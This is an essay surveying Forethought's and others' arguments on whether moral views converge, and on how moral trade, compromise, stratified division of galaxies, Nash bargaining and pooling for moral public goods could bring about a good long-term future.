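Internalists think that a moral belief always brings some motivation with it. This seems better for convergence, but it also gives people a reason to avoid moral inquiry if they suspect it would make them want to give up their galaxies. The motivation may also be weak. That might be enough in a very rich world, but not for anyone who has a stronger linear desire for something else.

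A realist could question whether the truth would be so alien. If we can know moral facts at all, we presumably know them partly through our intuitions, and a theory that contradicted nearly all of them would have little to support it. This suggests that the correct view would at least be recognisable. But if the target is narrow, people could recognise most of the view and still reject the part that matters most. They might agree that happiness and freedom are good but not want to create trillions of digital minds to enjoy them.

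Perhaps people could learn what is good by experiencing it. Forethought considers a view it calls meta-ethical hedonism, which holds that goodness is a property of conscious experiences and that encountering it makes you more likely to believe the experience is good. Such experiences would be a powerful influence on moral beliefs, because they could persuade any being capable of having them, including aliens and perhaps AI systems, without argument. People would also have a selfish reason to seek them out. If the best future is simply the one with the most wellbeing, self-interest might take people a long way towards it.

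Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this view but aren't confident in it, and they doubt that it would be enough. The best experiences may require a mind so different from yours that you couldn't have them and remain yourself, just as a bat couldn't find out what it is like to be human and remain a bat. People may also refuse to become machines for producing pleasure. Someone who wants wonderful experiences for themselves needn't want to create huge numbers of other minds to have them, and most of the value would come from those other minds. Contact with an experience may also be an unreliable guide to its value, since an addict can intensely want a drug without thinking that the experience is worth having.

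### If there are none

If there are no moral facts, people can still care about the future, but the "right" view has to be defined differently. The simplest proposal is that one outcome is better than another, from your perspective, if you prefer it. People would then converge on the right view only if they all came to share your current preferences, including your special concern for yourself. A more attractive proposal, idealising subjectivism, is that what is valuable from your perspective is what you would want after some ideal process of reflection. People could then converge if their ideal processes all led to the same preferences.

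Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that they would. One is that ethics has many free parameters, meaning questions that neither facts nor consistency can settle. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, and so agreed that the best future is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, they would still have to decide what counts as pleasure. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common.

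The two utilitarians also have to decide which experiences are best, out of an enormous number that no one has ever had, and which brains or computers produce them most efficiently. If antirealism is true, the experiences don't determine how valuable each one is. One utilitarian might fill a galaxy with serene contentment and the other might fill one with something like the excitement of falling in love, and each might think the other's galaxy was mostly wasted.

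Even people who usually agree may not agree on everything. If two people face ten questions and have an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others, their chance of agreeing on all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. People who aren't utilitarians have more questions to settle, such as how much pleasure to give up for the sake of knowledge.

The other reason is that the process of reflection also leaves choices open. You have to decide how much weight to give your intuitions compared with simple principles, which arguments should persuade you, and how far you are willing to move from the values you started with. Forethought cites Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values*, which discusses whether even one person's reflection has a single correct endpoint.

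Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to build intricate machines that bounce patterns of light between tiny mirrors. It can't explain why in terms he understands, but it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something wonderful, or gone mad. If Carlsmith's values are by definition whatever his ideal self wants, he needs to know which kinds of reflection are ideal and which are closer to brainwashing.

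Even full information can't tell you how to resolve a conflict between two things you want for their own sake, and the order in which you learn the facts may change what you end up valuing. You could use whichever procedure for reflecting on your values you prefer now, but you may be torn between several, and you would have no way to discover that your preference was a mistake. Asking which procedure your ideal self would choose is circular, because the procedure determines what your ideal self wants, and one that left you wanting only paperclips would also leave you glad you had gone through it.

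Carlsmith doesn't think this makes reflection useless. He expects that hardly any of his possible ideal selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagreed about much else. A grand bargain could use this limited agreement, since parties who can't agree on the best use of a galaxy may still agree to forbid some uses. There could be exceptions, because Carlsmith accepts that an agent could want to maximise suffering without making any mistake by its own standards.

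### Who would converge with whom

Some people who doubt that there are moral facts still expect moral views to converge considerably. Minds that evolved in social groups have faced similar problems, and evolution often produces similar solutions to similar problems. Camera-like eyes, for example, evolved separately in vertebrates and octopuses. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum gave a 45 percent chance that human morality will converge on something that at least some alien minds would also reach, a 15 percent chance that many humans will converge with one another but not with other minds, and a 40 percent chance that different people will end up with significantly different values. The contributor makes clear that these numbers are guesses.

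Forethought also thinks that convergence among humans alone is less likely than either broad convergence or almost none, although many people expect it. Shared human preferences seem too vague to pick out one use of matter from so many. Anything that united people would probably be a feature of the world, such as the strength of the arguments for the correct view, and other minds could respond to that too.

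If so, the usual picture of a bargain between humans and AI systems may be misleading. Either many AI systems would come to share our aims, or your neighbour's aims after reflection could be nearly as foreign to you as an AI system's. This is probably a bit too stark, since people with similar upbringings may well end up closer to each other than to strangers, though not close enough to agree on what to do with the galaxies.

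### Whether less is at stake without moral facts

One response is that what happens to the galaxies matters less if values don't converge. MacAskill thinks that in such a world he would be more likely to end up with values close to today's common sense, and less likely to care strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale. *Beyond Existential Risk* claims more generally that if realism is false, the moral stakes in how we use cosmic resources are much lower.

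A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's essay against maxipok objected that many antirealists would reject the general claim. Quasi-realists, for example, think that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing independent facts, but they still make the judgements that realists make. A quasi-realist who cares about the poor will insist that we should help them, and that we should have helped them even if we had felt differently. This view doesn't imply that helping the poor matters less if realism is false. The reader also couldn't see what "stakes" could mean apart from what people ought to do.

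I think of the two claims, only the general one is in trouble here.

The objection doesn't apply to MacAskill's prediction about his own values, but that prediction gives other people no reason to care less. People whose values turned out modest would also be easy to bargain with, because they would ask for little.

Forethought has a separate argument for concentrating on worlds where values broadly converge. Suppose values don't converge, and you start with a billionth of all power and increase your share a hundredfold over your lifetime. On Forethought's assumptions, this raises the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be if you held all the power. If values do converge, and a surviving future would reach 10 percent of its potential, you could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000, which seems easier. This may be good advice about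 where to put one's effort, but it doesn't make convergence more likely. It also gives less weight to the worlds where people would most need a bargain.

### Other obstacles, and an estimate

Even people who want the same future may not get it. Forethought calls the obstacles blockers, and extinction is the clearest example. Another is that the groups that expand fastest could end up with most of the galaxies. The outcome would then depend on what helps a group expand, not on what people would have chosen. False factual beliefs could also spread because they are catchy, and some might discourage people from questioning them. Or a few people could make permanent decisions early on that leave later generations unable to reach a mostly great future.

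A grand bargain might remove some of these blockers, for instance by limiting how fast anyone may expand. It would do little to correct a false belief that all the parties shared, and signing it too early could itself be a permanent mistake.

In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* led him to raise this to nearly 10 percent, and after studying them more closely he settled on 5 to 10 percent. This is a personal judgement, not the result of a model. It is also an average, so 7 percent could mean that every surviving future achieves 7 percent of its potential, or that 7 percent of them are perfect and the rest worthless. According to the essay, the main hope for a mostly great future is that a minority with the right values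 will be able to trade with everyone else.

If the estimate is roughly right, there is a lot of room to improve the future. MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and, if it survives, achieves 10 percent of its potential. Removing every risk to survival would add 2 percentage points to the expected value of the future, while making the future ideal whenever humanity survives would add 72. MacAskill grants that the second task is probably harder to make progress on.

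A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why we should aim at the narrow target, which we will probably miss, instead of steadily improving the society we have. The challenge seems fair, and it supports a bargain that reliably makes life better for all its parties over one that stakes everything on a single vision. Moorhouse also warns that a low percentage need not mean a bleak world. A future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than humanity has known.

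## Dividing resources according to what each side wants

People who never agree about the best future might still be able to give one another most of what they want. Forethought therefore sees trade between a minority with the right values and everyone else as the main hope for a mostly great future. That minority could be as small as about one person in a million, or roughly 8,000 people today.

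### Moral trade

*Moral trade* is an exchange that makes the world better according to each party's moral views. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals and gives about $100 a year to poverty charities. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat and doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to raise her donation to 1 percent of her income if Paul stops eating meat. By giving up meat, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year to poor people, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Ord also counts deals in which one side gains only money, such as paying a stranger to become a vegetarian, as long as a difference in moral views makes the deal possible.

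People who are directly opposed on an issue can trade too. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the two donations would cancel out, both should prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. They don't have to agree about how effective the charities are. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each will value the two donations together at $500 for their own cause. The trade still makes sense if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for their cause.

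There is little evidence about how well moral trade works, because people hardly ever do it. Vote swapping is the best-known exception. Before the American presidential election of 2000, websites such as Nader Trader introduced supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states to supporters of Al Gore in safe states, so that they could vote for each other's candidate. Each swap gave Gore a vote where it might matter without lowering Nader's share of the national vote, which had to reach 5 percent for him to get federal funding. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with equal donations to the Democrats and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of legal doubts.

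Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating bacon when she's away and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which even Paul may not know. Tomasik adds that opponents may each overestimate their own effectiveness, and that some donors may care more about showing which side they're on than about changing policy. Offering people money to give up something sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, although they may accept a deal in which the other side concedes something it considers sacred.

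Forethought expects advanced AI to remove many of these obstacles, because vast numbers of AI delegates could search for deals, draft them with little effort and perhaps make them binding. I expect this to help most by making deals easier to find and check, and to help less with people who dislike the very idea of trading with the enemy.

### Compromise instead of a contest

Tomasik's essay on compromise is about groups with different values racing to control the first advanced AI. In one toy example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the winner can impose its values on the whole reachable universe. If each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, its expected value from the race is 50.

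The welfarists could instead propose to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They could keep some of every species, and add robot animals or simulated wildlife that don't suffer. Because the two sides care most about different animals, each side might consider this 60 percent as good as total victory. Both would then get 60 percent for certain instead of an expected 50 percent.

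Tomasik illustrates the possible compromises with a curve. If the welfarists get a score of W, the best score the ecologists can get is

E = 100 − W²/100.

On this curve, the most that both sides can get at once is about 62 each. Many deals would therefore satisfy both sides if each thinks its chance of winning is 50 percent, but none would if each is convinced that its chance is 70 percent. Tomasik suggests that such overconfidence may help explain why animals fight over prizes they could have divided without injury.

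Compromise can also be unattractive to a side with increasing returns to resources. Suppose someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and wants to turn all available matter into one brain. Half the matter would produce only a quarter of the value, so a 50 percent chance of getting everything is twice as good as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Most people satisfy their most important wants first, so they have diminishing returns and a reason to compromise.

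### The Milky Way and everything else

Forethought applies the same idea to galaxies. Suppose most people have fairly common-sense values and would be happy with the common-sense utopia described earlier, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The larger group could turn the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians could have every other reachable galaxy, giving up only one in 20 billion. Each group would get a future very close to the best possible by its own standards.

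The utilitarians might get most of what they want even if they began with very little. Forethought compares them to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. This collector owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but might still acquire most of the coins, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. Nobody owns a galaxy yet, so the parties to a cosmic bargain would mostly trade options and claims on resources that they or their successors would reach later.

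People can make trades like this when they differ in which resources they want, where they want them, or when. In Tomasik's example, a group that wants to make paperclips needs planets with iron and carbon, while a group that wants to run simulations of happy lives needs stars for energy, so they can swap planets for stars. Some people may feel attached to our own solar system, while others don't mind where their resources are. Someone who wants to benefit people alive now needs resources soon, but someone more patient can wait for a larger amount.

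Attitudes toward *risk* may matter most. It may be impossible to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a cautious person could sell a claim on it to someone more willing to gamble. Two cautious sides can also gain by sharing a risk. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would have 1. Suppose each country cares about the logarithm of its resources, so that going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each country 5,000. Even a country with a 92 percent chance of winning would prefer the even split. If each country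 instead valued every unit equally, then at even odds it would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to give it up, unless the struggle itself would use up resources or do harm.

People can even trade resources based on the answer to an open question, if the answer affects one side's aims more than the other's. Suppose Ava would value resources much more if moral realism is true, while Ben would value them the same either way. They could agree that Ben gives Ava some of his resources if a later inquiry supports realism, and that Ava gives Ben some of hers if it doesn't. They would have to make the deal before anyone knew the answer, and choose a judge they both trusted.

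These trades are good only by the standards of the people who make them. If two groups divide up galaxies that a third group wanted to leave untouched, the third group may think the deal made the universe worse. Ord expects moral trade to benefit outsiders more often than it harms them, if people of every view take part. Voting could instead let a majority ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly. Forethought compares this to laws against psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly and which arguably do little harm to society.

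### Sharing the same galaxy

Two groups that want the same galaxy can sometimes share it by finding a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that scores highly on two or more views. For example, suppose a hedonist values only bliss and someone else mainly values wisdom. Separately, they might create some beings who are blissful but foolish and others who are wise but melancholy. Together, they could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Two views are *resource-compatible* if the same stock of resources can almost fully satisfy both, either through a hybrid good or because their holders want different parts of the stock.

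Hybrid goods can also change how people divide resources. Tomasik imagines that paperclip makers have twice as much power as staple makers, so the natural split is two thirds to one third. Then somebody designs a staple with room for paperclips inside. Suppose a galaxy of these staples holds half as many paperclips as a galaxy devoted to paperclips. The staple makers could ask for 40 percent of the galaxies and fill their staples with paperclips. The paperclip makers would get the other 60 percent plus the equivalent of 20 percent inside the staples, for a total of 80 percent instead of 67. The staple makers would get 40 percent instead of 33.

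### Stratified utopia

*Stratified Utopia* develops the idea of dividing the universe by distance from Earth. It distinguishes *mundane* values, such as raising children, partying at the weekend and being admired by friends, from *exotic* values, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values are satiable, meaning that extra resources eventually stop adding value, and they tend to concern the near future and physical things. Exotic values are linear, so each extra unit of resources adds as much value as the last. They give equal weight to all times, and simulations can often fulfil them as well as physical things can.

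In a stratified utopia, Earth and its surroundings serve mundane values and the distant galaxies serve exotic ones. The essay describes ten concentric levels. The innermost is a world much like ours but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Levels further out have very long lives, material abundance, redesigned bodies and virtual worlds. The outermost levels contain minds in states of optimised welfare, or matter arranged in ways we might not recognise as valuable. A reader asked whether someone who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth, and the author thought this was a plausible part of the bargain.

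The essay gives stratified utopia about a 5 percent chance of happening, based on four premises:

- *Efficient allocation* (75 percent): when people value different resources, the resources go to those who value them most.
- *Value composition* (50 percent): when the allocation happens, mundane and exotic values dominate and have comparable influence.
- *Resource compatibility* (45 percent): at that time, mundane values still favour near resources and exotic values still favour distant ones.
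- *Persistence* (30 percent): the allocation lasts once it is in place.

Multiplying these gives 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30, or about 5 percent. The author calls this a naive multiplication and says further thought could easily change the numbers. Without the premise about persistence, the product is about 17 percent, so by these estimates such a division is more likely to occur than to last. The multiplication is correct only if each percentage assumes the earlier premises are true. If the percentages are separate estimates and the premises tend to be true together, the chance of all four could be as high as 30 percent.

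The essay argues that resources would be allocated efficiently because several quite different processes would lead to the same division. In a market, people with mundane values would sell distant galaxies they don't care about in return for guarantees about what they do care about. A dictator with both kinds of values would use each resource for the purpose it suits best. Even in a war, each side might spend most of its strength on what it wants most. A reader found the argument about war unconvincing and expected the winner to take everything, which does seem more likely if one side is much stronger. The author also accepted the criticism that the essay starts from an attractive future and looks for reasons to expect it.

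Value composition could fail if one group gains nearly all the power, or if people build AI systems that want the stars for strange purposes of their own. According to the essay, aliens might also limit humanity to between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which could be too few to satisfy even mundane values. This seems the least serious of the problems, because on the earlier low estimate of the number of stars, 100,000 galaxies would still give each of ten billion people half a million stars.

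Resource compatibility is harder to judge. Some attachments, such as a believer's to Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges, can't move to another galaxy. But people who only want to be richer than their neighbours may tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, and it might start claiming galaxies for them. The essay argues that people compete for status mostly through expensive things, and that distant stars would be cheap. This may be right for a while, but not if owning galaxies itself became a mark of status. People can also dispute nearby resources in ways that extra galaxies wouldn't obviously settle. For example, some people would mourn if no one ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

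The moral case for the division is that nobody has to give up much. People with exotic values get 99 percent of the universe, which is 99 percent as good for them as having all of it. People with mundane values get 1 percent, which also gives them about 99 percent of what they could want. The essay adds that no one in the best future should have to mourn the loss of something, which is one reason it divides space instead of time. If people with mundane values controlled everything for a million years and people with exotic values then took over, someone would eventually convert the first group's descendants and sacred places into something else.

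Still, the people who accept 1 percent may be making a mistake. If longer reflection would lead them to care about scale, they will have given up almost the whole universe for things they could have had anyway. The essay also proposes firewalls that keep people in the inner levels from learning about the outer ones, so that cosmic projects don't make ordinary life seem trivial. People behind a firewall couldn't find out that they wanted a different bargain, which makes the proposal hard to reconcile with the weight the essay gives to what they would mourn.

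### Working out the bargain

Economists have several rules for predicting or recommending a division when two parties could both gain from a deal. The *Nash solution* is the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. This favours outcomes in which both parties gain something, since the product is zero if either gains nothing. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is based on the most each party could gain if the other gained nothing. It gives both parties the same proportion of that maximum, and makes the proportion as large as possible. Under either rule, multiplying all of one party's scores by ten leaves the division unchanged, so nobody has to decide whose satisfaction is more intense.

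*Stratified Utopia* applies both rules to an example. Let x be the share of near resources that goes to people with exotic values, and let y be their share of distant resources. The mundane side's score is

U_m = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y),

and the exotic side's score is

U_e = x + 100y.

Each side therefore values its favourite kind of resource a hundred times as much as the other kind. If they fail to agree, they split everything equally, so x and y are both one half. The mundane side gets 50 points from near resources and 0.5 from distant ones, for a total of 50.5. The exotic side also gets 50.5.

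If they trade so that the mundane side has all the near resources and the exotic side has all the distant ones, then x = 0 and y = 1, and each side scores 100. Each has gained 49.5, and the product of the gains is 49.5 × 49.5, or about 2,450. If the exotic side also took a tenth of the near resources, the mundane side would score 90 and the exotic side 100.1, and the product would fall to about 1,959. No other division gives a higher product than the full trade, so it is the Nash solution. It is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because each side could have gained at most 49.995 and both get 99 percent of that. Without trading, either side would need about 99 percent of both the near and distant resources to score 100.

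Unequal power changes the result. If the ecologists in Tomasik's example have an 80 percent chance of winning, the disagreement point becomes 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. On the curve he uses, the Nash solution gives them about 89 and 33, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is almost the same. Both sides gain, but the stronger one still gets far more of what it wants. Bargaining is harder with three or more groups, because some of them may do better by leaving the general agreement and making a deal among themselves.

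A party whose wants are nearly satisfied may also get more than it needs. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers a person with two parts that bargain by the Nash rule, one with linear preferences and the other with logarithmic ones. As the person gets richer, the linear part receives a growing share. The same mathematics applies to two people who will get nothing unless they agree. If they divide 1,000 stars and the logarithmic person values x stars at ln(1 + x), that person gets about 16 percent. With a hundred billion stars, the share falls to about 4 percent. That is still more than four billion stars, most of which the person would hardly miss, so such a bargain may favour linear preferences less than the 99-to-1 split does.

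### When both sides want the distant galaxies

The gains in the essay's example depend entirely on the two sides wanting different things. Suppose the mundane side changes its mind and comes to value distant galaxies as much as the exotic side does. Its score becomes

U_m = (1 − x) + 100(1 − y),

while the exotic side's score is still x + 100y. An equal split gives each side 50.5, as before. But the two scores now add up to 101 however the parties divide the resources, so one side can gain a point only if the other loses one. The best bargain is the equal split they already had, and the gains from trade have fallen from 49.5 each to zero.

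Tomasik makes the same point about paperclips and staples when neither can contain the other. If the paperclip makers have a two-thirds chance of winning everything, and both sides care only about their expected amount, a guaranteed two-to-one split is worth as much to each side as the contest. Both sides would still save whatever a fight would destroy, but they would gain nothing from the exchange itself.

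People who want galaxies but remain especially attached to Earth would be somewhere in between. Suppose the mundane side values the near resources and the distant ones at 100 each in total. An equal split gives it 100 and the exotic side 50.5. In the Nash solution, the mundane side takes all the near resources and about a quarter of the distant ones, and each side gains 24.75 over the equal split, half as much as in the original example.

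This gives people with modest wants a reason to exaggerate. If the mundane side still has its original preferences but convinces the exotic side that it has these new ones, it will get a quarter of the galaxies. Its score will rise from 100 to 100.25, while the exotic side's will fall from 100 to 75.25. Victoria had a similar problem when she couldn't tell whether Paul would have given up meat anyway.

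Leaving aside threats, which could undo the gains from any bargain, Forethought thinks trade is likely to produce a mostly great future unless the correct moral view is linear. People with linear views need hybrid goods to gain from trade, and those gains are limited. Suppose two people with linear preferences each own one galaxy and put no value on what the other does with theirs. At best, they would fill both galaxies with a hybrid that is nearly perfect for both of them. Each would get almost two galaxies' worth of value instead of one, so the trade can at most double what each of them has. If the hybrid is only 60 percent as good as each person's favourite use, each gets 1.2 galaxies' worth. If it is less than 50 percent as good, they are better off each using their own galaxy as they like. To multiply everyone's value by 100, a hundred equal owners would have to find one use of matter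 that is nearly ideal on all their different views, and such a use probably doesn't exist.

Having similar values doesn't necessarily make it easier to compromise. Annie and Bob both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods. Claudia mainly cares about nature. No temple can satisfy both Annie and Bob, even though they seem to have more in common. But Annie and Claudia might agree on temples in unspoiled forests. If each thinks these are 90 percent as good as her ideal, both end up with 1.8 times as much value as before. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences" effect. It doesn't apply when the differences really are small. If Bob thought worshipping Annie's god was 90 percent as good as worshipping his own, he would have little to gain from trade because he would already be nearly satisfied.

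The limit on a side's gains is higher when it has much less than the other side. Suppose a majority owns 90 galaxies and doesn't care about the welfare of digital minds, while a minority owns 10 and cares about nothing else. Treating digital minds well would reduce each galaxy's value to the majority by 1 percent, and would give the minority half of what it could achieve by owning that galaxy itself. The minority gives the majority one galaxy, and in return the majority treats digital minds well in all 91 of its galaxies. At 99 percent of their full value, those 91 galaxies are worth slightly more to the majority than its original 90. The minority has 9 galaxies plus the equivalent of 45.5 more, so it has gone from 10 to 54.5.

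These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the minority being fairly easy to please. If the minority values its ideal use of a galaxy a thousand times more than the majority's improved use, improvements in 90 galaxies are worth less than a tenth of a galaxy to it. The majority would still want about nine tenths of a galaxy to make up for the changes, so there would be no deal. A minority with narrower goals gains less from improving how others use their galaxies, so it has more need of its own.

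A minority can buy galaxies from people with satiable preferences, but it has to compete with everyone else who wants them. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists will be about one in a hundred of those with linear preferences of any kind. If everyone starts with an equal share, and people with linear preferences buy almost all the galaxies in proportion to their wealth, the altruists' share will rise from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent.

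That is a tenfold gain, but it would still leave the future far from mostly great. If the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the others, a 1 percent share brings the future to only about 1.1 percent of its potential, even if all the altruists have found the right view. The gain would also shrink if wealth and reflection gave more people linear preferences. If half of all people wanted as many galaxies as possible, trade would only double the altruists' share. To gain much more from one another, people with linear preferences would probably need some further good that they all valued at least a little.

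## Pooling resources for goods that many people value

Forethought uses an example to show how much people with linear preferences could gain from a good they all value slightly. A million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each owner values a galaxy of the shared good, whoever provides it, a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own simulations.

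If every owner builds simulations, each gets a value of 1. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, though nobody has become less selfish. A hybrid good would probably benefit them far less.

The shared good in this example is a *moral public good*, meaning that many people want it to exist for moral reasons and nobody can withhold it from those who didn't pay. A harbour can charge ships for using its lighthouse, but no one can charge you when distant strangers flourish, even if you want them to. Pooling also requires people's values to partly agree, because people who agreed completely would pay for the shared good anyway, and people with nothing in common would have no shared good to pay for.

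In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) described the same problem with poverty relief. He wrote that poverty distressed him and that he would benefit equally from its relief whoever paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to contribute, "provided everyone else did".

The AI researcher Christiano (2020) added a numerical example in *Moral public goods*. A kingdom has a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants together. Welfare grows with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so they value a dollar given to a peasant at only a hundredth of a dollar kept. A tax of one dollar on every noble sends $1,000 to the peasants, which each noble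 values ten times as much as the dollar they paid. On these assumptions, the nobles' ideal tax would take about 45 percent of their income, yet none of them would give anything voluntarily.

### Ten billion people and 100 trillion dollars

Forethought's main model adds ordinary needs. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g,

where x is what they spend on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend.

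An extra dollar of basics is worth 1/(2√x), which falls as a person buys more. An extra dollar is always worth 0.025 when spent on simulations and five trillionths when spent on the shared good, which is one five-billionth as much.

Suppose one ruler has all the money. The ruler spends $400 on basics, at which point another dollar of basics is worth only 0.025, and spends the rest on simulations and nothing on the shared good.

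If everyone has an equal share but people don't coordinate, each person has $10,000 and reasons in the same way, spending $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations. Across 10 billion people, this comes to $4 trillion for basics and $96 trillion for simulations, and again nothing for the shared good.

Now suppose the 10 billion people can make a binding agreement to spend alike. Each dollar that a person gives up then puts $10 billion into the shared good, which is worth

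10^10 × 5 × 10^−12 = 0.05

to that person. This is twice the value of a dollar of simulations, so nobody buys any simulations. They buy basics until another dollar of those is worth 0.05, which happens at $100, and put the other $9,900 into the shared good. The total is $99 trillion.

| | Basics | Simulations | Shared good | Utility per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion (ruler only) |
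| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Equal shares, coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Coordination nearly doubles everyone's utility because each person gets $10 billion of the shared good for every dollar they contribute. A ruler gets no such discount, because they have nobody to share the cost with, and would lose enormously by handing out equal shares.

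The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If the same people cared twice as much about the shared good, it would get $99.75 trillion instead of $99 trillion, but if they cared less than half as much, it would get nothing. With their original preferences, an agreement among fewer than 5 billion of them would not be worth making. Forethought tentatively considers it quite plausible that people will value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will reach a few billion. If the ratio is a few thousand, an agreement among the residents of a small town might be enough.

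So how altruistic people are may matter less than one would expect. Billionaires today give away very little, but we can't infer from what each gives alone how much they would vote to make all billionaires pay.

### Preferences with other shapes

The model assumes that neither simulations nor the shared good has diminishing returns. Suppose instead that both do, and that each of a hundred people gets √x in value from private spending x and ½√g from total spending g on the shared good. A single ruler with all the money would put 20 percent of it into the shared good. A hundred people with equal shares would together put in about 0.25 percent without coordination and about 96 percent with it.

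Dividing power among people who can't coordinate therefore makes the outcome much worse here. A single ruler soon has enough private goods and turns to other aims, but a hundred people all have private wants to satisfy first, and each hopes the others will fund the shared goods. Forethought shows that the same ranking holds whenever the two kinds of spending have returns of the form x^a and g^b, with a and b between 0 and 1.

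Even with perfect coordination, concentrating power can leave more for a shared good if people's private wants have a definite limit. Suppose each person values private spending at 1 per unit up to one unit and at nothing beyond that, and values the shared good at 0.005 per unit. A ruler with 1,000 units keeps one and gives 999 to the shared good. If a hundred people hold the 1,000 units instead and each agrees to contribute one more unit, each gains 100 × 0.005, or 0.5, which is less than the value of their first private unit. They each keep one, and the shared good gets 900. If they valued the shared good at 0.02 per unit, each would gain 2 from the same agreement, and they would contribute everything.

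This exception seems to matter fairly little when dividing galaxies. If private wants have a limit, meeting them for ten billion people will take very little of the reachable universe.

A more serious exception is that some people may spend a fixed fraction of their resources on moral aims, however much those resources can achieve. Someone who gives 3 percent of their income to charity rarely starts giving 30 percent on hearing that charities are ten times as effective as they thought. Coordination reduces the resources needed to produce the shared good, but neither coordination nor spreading power changes how much such people spend on it. Forethought shows that a person would behave this way if their selfish and moral parts struck a Nash bargain and had similarly shaped preferences. In that bargain, though, the moral part values its own spending and not the total that everyone spends, so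 the good is no longer a public one.

Of these cases, fixed fractions come closest to how people behave now. Optimists might reply that people formed their giving habits in a world where one person's donation hardly affected the total, and that they might vote for much higher spending than they choose alone. Voters in rich countries accept taxes far above what most of them give to charity, but much of that money pays for things they use themselves, so this is weak evidence about what they would pay for distant galaxies.

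### Why people might not pay

The million galaxy owners in the earlier example face a free-rider problem. If all but one of them switch to the shared good, the one who doesn't still gets the benefit of the other 999,999 galaxies, worth 999.999, plus a private galaxy worth 1. That comes to 1,000.999, compared with 1,000 for joining in. Each owner does slightly better by staying out whatever the others do, but if they all stay out, each gets only 1.

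Forethought at first hoped that advanced AI would solve the free-rider problem by making contracts easy to draft and enforce. The natural candidate is an assurance contract, in which people promise to contribute only if enough others do too. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody has a reason to hold out, because the deal would fail without them. But the deal then also fails if just one person among a million refuses because they are stubborn or confused, or because their values were misjudged.

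Lowering the threshold to 90 percent brings back the temptation to let others sign. Suppose a thousand people each value each dollar spent on the shared good at one cent, and the contract takes a dollar from each signer if at least 900 sign. Any contributions beyond $900 go to waste. If the contract succeeds, everyone gets $9 worth of the shared good, so a signer gains $8 and a non-signer gains $9.

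Your signature matters only if exactly 899 others sign, in which case it brings you 8. If 900 or more others sign, it costs you 1 for nothing. You are indifferent between signing and not signing when

8 × Pr(exactly 899 others sign) = Pr(at least 900 others sign).

If everyone signs with the same probability, this equation holds when that probability is about 89.5 percent. The contract then succeeds only about a third of the time, even though everyone would gain eight times what they contributed.

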